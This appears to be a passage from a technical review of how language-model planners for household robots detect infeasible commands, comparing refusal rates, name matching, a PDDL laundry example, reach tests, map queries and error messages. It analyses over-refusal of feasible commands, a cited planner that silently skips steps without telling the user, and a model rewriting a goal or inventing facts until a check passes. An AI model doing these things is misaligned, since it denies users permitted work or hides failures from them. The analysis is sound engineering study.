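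| Rates taken from | Infeasible declined | Feasible declined | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| *MEGA-GUI*, most detailed prompt | 68.5% | 3.3% | 34 | 31 | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues, small model told to abstain | 75.9% | about 58% | 38 | about 550 | 94% |

The *MEGA-GUI* prompt misses more infeasible commands than the invented prompt but produces a third as many false refusals. When most commands are feasible, a small change in the false refusal rate matters more than a large change in the share of infeasible commands caught.

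The share of refusals that are mistaken also depends on how common infeasible commands are. If 300 of the 1,000 commands were infeasible, the invented prompt would produce 270 correct refusals and 70 mistaken ones, so only 21% of its refusals would be mistaken. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about a third of the questions volunteers wrote lacked something the robot needed. In *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding*, 13 of 258 instructions (5%) are infeasible. Neither figure measures what people ask a robot at home.

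Compared with a planner that never declines, the invented prompt prevents 45 bad plans and adds 95 false refusals, so it is worth using if a bad plan is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as a false refusal (95 ÷ 45). A plan that puts knives in the wrong place probably meets that condition, but one that sends the robot on a wasted trip to look for a mug may not.

Overall accuracy can hide this choice. If 50 of 1,000 commands are infeasible, a planner that never declines makes the right decision 95% of the time but catches none of the infeasible commands. The invented prompt makes the right decision 90% of the time, even though it catches most of them.

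Every evaluation should therefore report two rates separately:

- the share of infeasible commands that the planner declines
- the share of feasible commands that it wrongly declines

An evaluation should also report how many commands each rate is based on. The Persian benchmark's test set has 99 instructions, of which about five are infeasible, so a single error changes the rate on infeasible instructions by about 20 percentage points.

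## Which checks outside the language model catch an infeasible command?

Even with a good prompt, a language model will write plans for some commands that the robot can't carry out. Other software can catch many of these plans by checking them against what the robot has recorded about the home and its own body. The table compares five such checks.

| Check | What it tests | When it runs | What it misses |
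|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Whether every object in the plan is in the scene description | Once there is a plan | Real objects put to the wrong use |
| Symbolic planner | Whether any sequence of skills reaches the written goal | Before the robot moves | Errors in the formal model or the goal |
| Reach test | Whether the robot can get to the object | Before the robot moves | Weight, grip and broken appliances |
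| Map query | Whether the map contains the object, room or route | Before there is a goal | Whatever the map omits or has wrong |
| Error messages | Whether each step ran | During execution | Steps that run without achieving the aim |

### Matching names

The simplest check tests whether each object in the plan exists. It stops a plan that uses a missing washing machine, but not one that runs the shower instead.

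An exact comparison also rejects good plans that use a synonym, such as "bucket" for "pail". Software can instead pick the listed name with the closest meaning, but the closest one may be wrong. Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback*, give three examples of errors from a matcher that picked the closest action and object for each step. It turned "Close the fridge" into a command to switch the fridge off, and "Wait for the toast to be ready" into a command to drink the toaster. It also got the toothpaste and the toothbrush the wrong way round. A minimum similarity score would block some of these matches, but also some correct synonyms.

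Errors in the scene description can make the check stop a plan that would work or pass one that won't. The check stops a plan to fetch a mug if the robot's detector overlooked the mug, and it passes a plan that needs a washing machine if the detector mistook a tumble dryer for one.

Many faulty plans contain no invented names. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran tests in which the task descriptions listed every object. Only 1.3% of the plans written in advance for solvable tasks were malformed, a category that includes made-up objects. But 46 to 64%, depending on the prompting method, contained an action whose conditions weren't met, and a name check would have passed nearly all of those.

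### Searching for a plan

A symbolic planner, the kind of search algorithm used in classical planning, does check those conditions. In this invented PDDL example, the robot is holding a pair of trousers beside an unplugged washing machine.

```
(define (domain laundry)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types clothes machine)
  (:predicates (holding ?c - clothes)
               (inside ?c - clothes ?m - machine)
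               (plugged-in ?m - machine)
               (running ?m - machine))
  (:action load
    :parameters (?c - clothes ?m - machine)
    :precondition (holding ?c)
    :effect (and (inside ?c ?m) (not (holding ?c))))
  (:action start
    :parameters (?m - machine)
    :precondition (plugged-in ?m)
    :effect (running ?m)))

(define (problem wash-trousers)
  (:domain laundry)
  (:objects trousers - clothes washer - machine)
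  (:init (holding trousers))
  (:goal (and (inside trousers washer) (running washer))))
```

At first, the robot can only load the trousers. After that it can do nothing, because "start" requires the washer to be plugged in. That fact isn't in the initial state, and no action makes it true. The planner therefore finds two reachable states, neither of which has the washer running, and reports that the problem is unsolvable. If the initial state included the line "(plugged-in washer)", the planner would return a plan with two steps, load and start.

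Larger problems can be harder to prove unsolvable. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) compares several programs on unsolvable problems in which actions take time. One program, OPTIC, identified 101 problems as unsolvable before it began to search, because no robot had enough battery charge to move. Another group of problems was hard for every program, and several programs had to explore a number of states that multiplied with each extra item.

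The message "unsolvable" also doesn't help a user who wants clean trousers. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls explaining unsolvability a largely open problem. It proposes finding waypoints that every plan would have to pass through and reporting one that the robot can't reach. In the example, one waypoint is having the washer plugged in, so the robot could report that the washer has no power.

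A bigger risk is an error in the formal model. *OntoPlan* includes a comparison with DELTA, a system in which GPT-4o writes the formal model itself. DELTA returned no plan for 84 of 150 feasible tasks. In 61 of these, GPT-4o referred to objects it hadn't declared, mostly rooms, doors or stairs. In 18, it left out facts about the initial state, as the laundry file would if the washer were actually plugged in. In the other five, it misused predicates or variables. If DELTA had reported each failure as "This can't be done", it would have falsely refused more than half of the feasible commands.

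In *OntoPlan*'s own system, the language model writes the goal and any constraints, and the software takes the facts from a stored map. The system returned a plan for 149 of the same 150 tasks.

### Can language models do this themselves?

A separate planner would matter less if language models reliably recognised unsolvable problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on Blocksworld, in which a robot arm restacks blocks. They made 100 small problems unsolvable by adding a condition to each goal. They also tested a version in which random strings replaced the meaningful names.

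| o1-preview's answer | Ordinary names (%) | Random names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problem: reports that no plan exists | 27 | 16 |
| Unsolvable problem: empty plan with no explanation | 19 | 5 |
| Unsolvable problem: full plan, which can't work | 54 | 79 |
| Solvable problem: wrongly called impossible | 0 | 11.5 |

Valmeekam and colleagues count the empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only if the goal has already been met. Earlier models generally did not call any of the problems impossible.

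The prompt may have lowered these rates. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an earlier evaluation of the same model, includes a prompt for unsolvable problems that asks only for a sequence of actions.

Even with an explicit option to answer "unsolvable", the models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested still missed unsolvable tasks. Of the 22 unsolvable cases that models recognised when planning in advance, 13 came from a single task, in which no gripper could pick up a ball. When the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it, the agents recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

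A search algorithm can check every state in a Blocksworld problem of this size, because five blocks can be in at most 866 states, counting those with a block in the gripper. Valmeekam and colleagues report a symbolic planner's results only for solvable problems. The planner solved all 600, averaging 0.12 seconds per problem, while o1-preview solved 97.8% and averaged about 40 seconds.

Two studies from 2026 test newer models, but on software tool use instead of robot planning. Sun and colleagues found that models detected an explicit contradiction in their instructions far more often than missing information. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents often continued without a capability the task required. No model was best both at completing feasible tasks and at stopping on infeasible ones, so a developer can't assume that a model with a high success rate on feasible tasks will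 also stop when it should.

### Testing reach

The laundry file takes for granted that the robot can get to the washer. Ly, Lu and Havoutis (2024), in *InteLiPlan*, describe a planner for home robots that tests this before it acts:

1. The software takes the object's name from the command and checks whether the camera can see it.
2. If so, it looks for a way for the robot to reach the object without a collision, using 200 sampled positions in the workspace.
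3. A small language model receives both results as text, together with the command and the most recent failure.
4. The model writes either the steps or a message to the user about what went wrong.

Depending on the cause, the robot may report that it can't find the object, can't reach it, or has found more than one. The user can then reply, for instance, that the object is in the cupboard, and the model makes a new plan that includes opening the cupboard.

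Ly and colleagues ran the planner on two real robots, with ten trials per robot in each of three situations. Both robots planned correctly every time when the object was in view and within reach, and every time when it was out of view and they had to report this before planning again. When the object was first out of view and then out of reach, each robot succeeded in nine of ten trials. In all these trials the task became possible once the user helped, so they don't show how the robot would respond to a request for something the household doesn't own.

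A correct test result is useful only if the language model acts on it. In a separate evaluation with unfamiliar commands and objects, a Mistral model given only examples in its prompt both reported the problem and recovered from it in 36% of cases. After training on 300 samples, the same model did both in 95% of cases. A developer could avoid this dependence on the model by having the software report failed tests directly to the user.

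The reach test took 5 to 5.5 seconds, most of the planning time. It tries only a sample of positions, so it can miss a route that exists and cause a false refusal. Trying more positions would make this rarer but take longer. The test also doesn't check whether a crate is too heavy or whether the gripper can turn a dial.

Plans that passed the check seldom failed when the robot carried them out. On SayCan's 101 commands, the system planned correctly for 83% and carried out 82%. SayCan, which used estimated chances of success, planned correctly for 84% and carried out 74%, though on a different robot.

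### Querying a map

A map query can reveal a problem before the language model writes a goal. *OntoPlan*'s map stores a building's rooms, doors, stairs and objects, and how they are related. The language model can search it for an object, limit the search to one room or floor, or request a route between two places. It then writes a summary with a line for anything it didn't find.

The researchers gave the system ten infeasible instructions in a three-floor house with 385 objects. The last column of the table is a stricter reading of the published replies and isn't part of the original scoring.

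| Instruction | Obstacle | Response | Names the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the skateboard from the living room | No skateboard in the house | Found none in either living room; asks where else it might be | Yes |
| Bring the chair from the kitchen on floor A | No chair there | Found none; asks for another location | Yes |
| Find the juice in the laundry room and bring it to the kitchen | No laundry room | The juice is already in the kitchen; asks whether the user needs anything else | No |
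| Bring the remote control from the side table | No remote control in the house | Found none on the side tables; asks for its location | Yes |
| Take the briefcase out of the cabinet | No briefcase in the house | Asks for its colour, size or other features | No |
| Turn on the book | A book has no switch | Plans to turn on a lamp | No |
| Put the refrigerator inside the microwave | It doesn't fit | Mentions the size; asks what the user wants to achieve | Yes |
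| Take a book to another floor without using the stairs | Every route uses the stairs | Explains this; asks whether to use them anyway | Yes |
| Fetch the laptop from the 4th floor | No 4th floor | Found no laptops on the 4th floor; asks for another location | No |
| Bring all five books from the living room | Only three there | Names the three; asks whether to bring just those | Yes |

The researchers class nine responses as clarification requests and the response about the lamp as a misdirected plan. On the stricter reading, only six name the obstacle. The reply about the laptop suggests that the house has a fourth floor. The reply about the juice does not mention that the laundry room is missing, and the juice in the kitchen may not be the one the user meant. In another test, apparently in the same house, the system found a second juice in a bathroom.

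The two comparison systems couldn't ask questions. DELTA returned no plan for eight of the ten instructions, and SayPlan, which searches a map and then has the language model write the plan, returned none for seven. DELTA also returned no plan for 84 of the 150 feasible tasks, and SayPlan for 51, so a missing plan doesn't necessarily mean that the system declined the instruction.

It is also unclear how often *OntoPlan*'s system questions commands it could carry out. In the main test, the software answered every question with a fixed instruction to make reasonable assumptions and continue, and the success rates don't show how often the system asked. The map in these tests was complete and correct, but a robot's own map of a home may not be.

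### Error messages during execution

An error message arrives only after the robot has tried something. Bhat and colleagues built a planner that uses such messages to correct itself:

1. One language model writes the steps in ordinary words.
2. A second language model turns each step into a command, or outputs a marker to skip the step if no command fits.
3. The simulator or robot tries the command. If it fails, the first model receives the error message and writes new steps from that point on.
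4. Once the planner has used up a set number of corrections, the software moves on to the next step even if the last one failed.

Error messages raised a GPT-4 planner's success rate on ten VirtualHome tasks from 38% to 54%. But on average, the planner met 70% of a task's goal conditions without the messages and 69% with them. The sample was small, and results varied between runs.

The procedure ends when it reaches the last step, whether or not the steps worked, and never reports that the task can't be done. In one example from the second model's prompt, a step in doing laundry is to add detergent. The simulator has detergent but no action for adding it, and the right answer is to skip the step. A robot that followed this example would wash the clothes without detergent and not tell anyone.

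Error messages are also imperfect evidence of infeasibility. One sample message reads "Script is impossible to execute", which doesn't show whether an object is missing or the action is wrong. The simulator accepted only 94% of the commands that people chose by hand, partly because of its own limitations. A plan can also run without errors and still fail. With Google's PaLM 2 model, a robot arm sometimes completed every step but left the objects in an arrangement that didn't match the instruction.

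A program can also test each action just before the robot takes it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues propose this for their agents, because it would turn a dangerous attempt into a harmless message. They leave open whether the agents would then recover.

### When the goal changes instead

These checks all test something derived from the user's command, such as an object's name, a goal or a step, rather than the command itself. The language model usually wrote what is being tested, so a plan can pass and still do the wrong thing. In *OntoPlan*, all 149 plans for feasible tasks ran without a failed step in the symbolic test, but 16 of them did not do what the user had asked. Thirteen used the wrong object or place, such as a bedroom when the user had said "the study". Two left out part of the goal, and one ignored a request to avoid a corridor.

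The problem could be worse when a command is infeasible and the software returns errors until some plan passes. In the laundry example, the language model could respond to "unsolvable" with any of these changes:

| Change to the laundry file | Planner's new result | In the home |
|---|---|---|
| Adds that the washer is plugged in | A plan exists | The robot presses the button on a machine without power |
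| Removes the condition that the washer is running | A plan exists | The clothes lie in the machine, still dirty |
| Makes a running shower the goal and adds the skill for it | A plan exists | The shower runs |

An error-free check will reject every plan for an infeasible command. Any plan that passes must therefore pursue a different goal or rely on a false assumption. If the planner has to retry until a plan passes, with no option to reject the command, it will either run out of attempts or have one of these flawed plans accepted.

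This is an inference from how such loops work. Neither *OntoPlan* nor Bhat and colleagues report how often the goal changes between attempts, and their main tests contain only feasible tasks. In *OntoPlan*'s main test, the symbolic planner succeeded on its first call in 145 of 150 tasks, so at most four of the returned plans followed a failed call. The lamp example shows that the language model can turn an infeasible request into a feasible one, but the published output doesn't show whether the planner had rejected an earlier goal.

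Both systems have partial safeguards. Bhat and colleagues repeat the original command in every request for a correction. *OntoPlan*'s prompt forbids the model to drop conditions when it tries again, but lets it reword them, which could change their meaning.

*Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) aims to make unsolvable planning models solvable. That suits an engineer who has reason to think the model is wrong. A household robot usually can't assume this, because the problem may be in the command.

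### Comparing the goal with the command

One remedy is to store the conditions that the command requires before planning starts, and to compare them with the goal of the final plan. If R is the set of stored conditions and F the set of conditions in the final goal, the rule is:

run the plan only if R ⊆ F and every initial fact comes from the scene description

In the laundry example, R contains "trousers inside washer" and "washer running". If a correction removes the second condition, F no longer includes all of R, and the software blocks the plan. It can then report the missing condition: "I can put the trousers in the washing machine, but I can't start it because it isn't plugged in. Should I put them in anyway?" The second half of the rule blocks a correction that adds the missing power supply.

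The loop also needs a way to end by reporting that the task can't be done. That report is justified only if the formal model is sound, and the researchers' analysis of DELTA's failures suggests how to test this. They checked each file for undeclared objects and misused predicates, then added the true facts from the scene and ran the planner again. A robot's software could do the same. If the problem becomes solvable, the fault was in the file. If it remains unsolvable, the robot can report that the task can't be done, as far as its map shows. If the robot runs out of attempts, it should report that it couldn't find a plan.

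None of these papers tests this remedy. Its weakness is that a language model would probably write the stored conditions too. If the model interprets "Turn on the book" as a request for the lamp from the start, R and F agree and the plan passes. *OntoPlan* lists checks on the chosen objects and conditions as future work. One simple check would flag any object in the goal that the command doesn't mention and have the robot ask about it. This would catch the lamp, but the robot would also ask about the computer in a plan for "Write an email", so the check suits commands that name the objects they involve.
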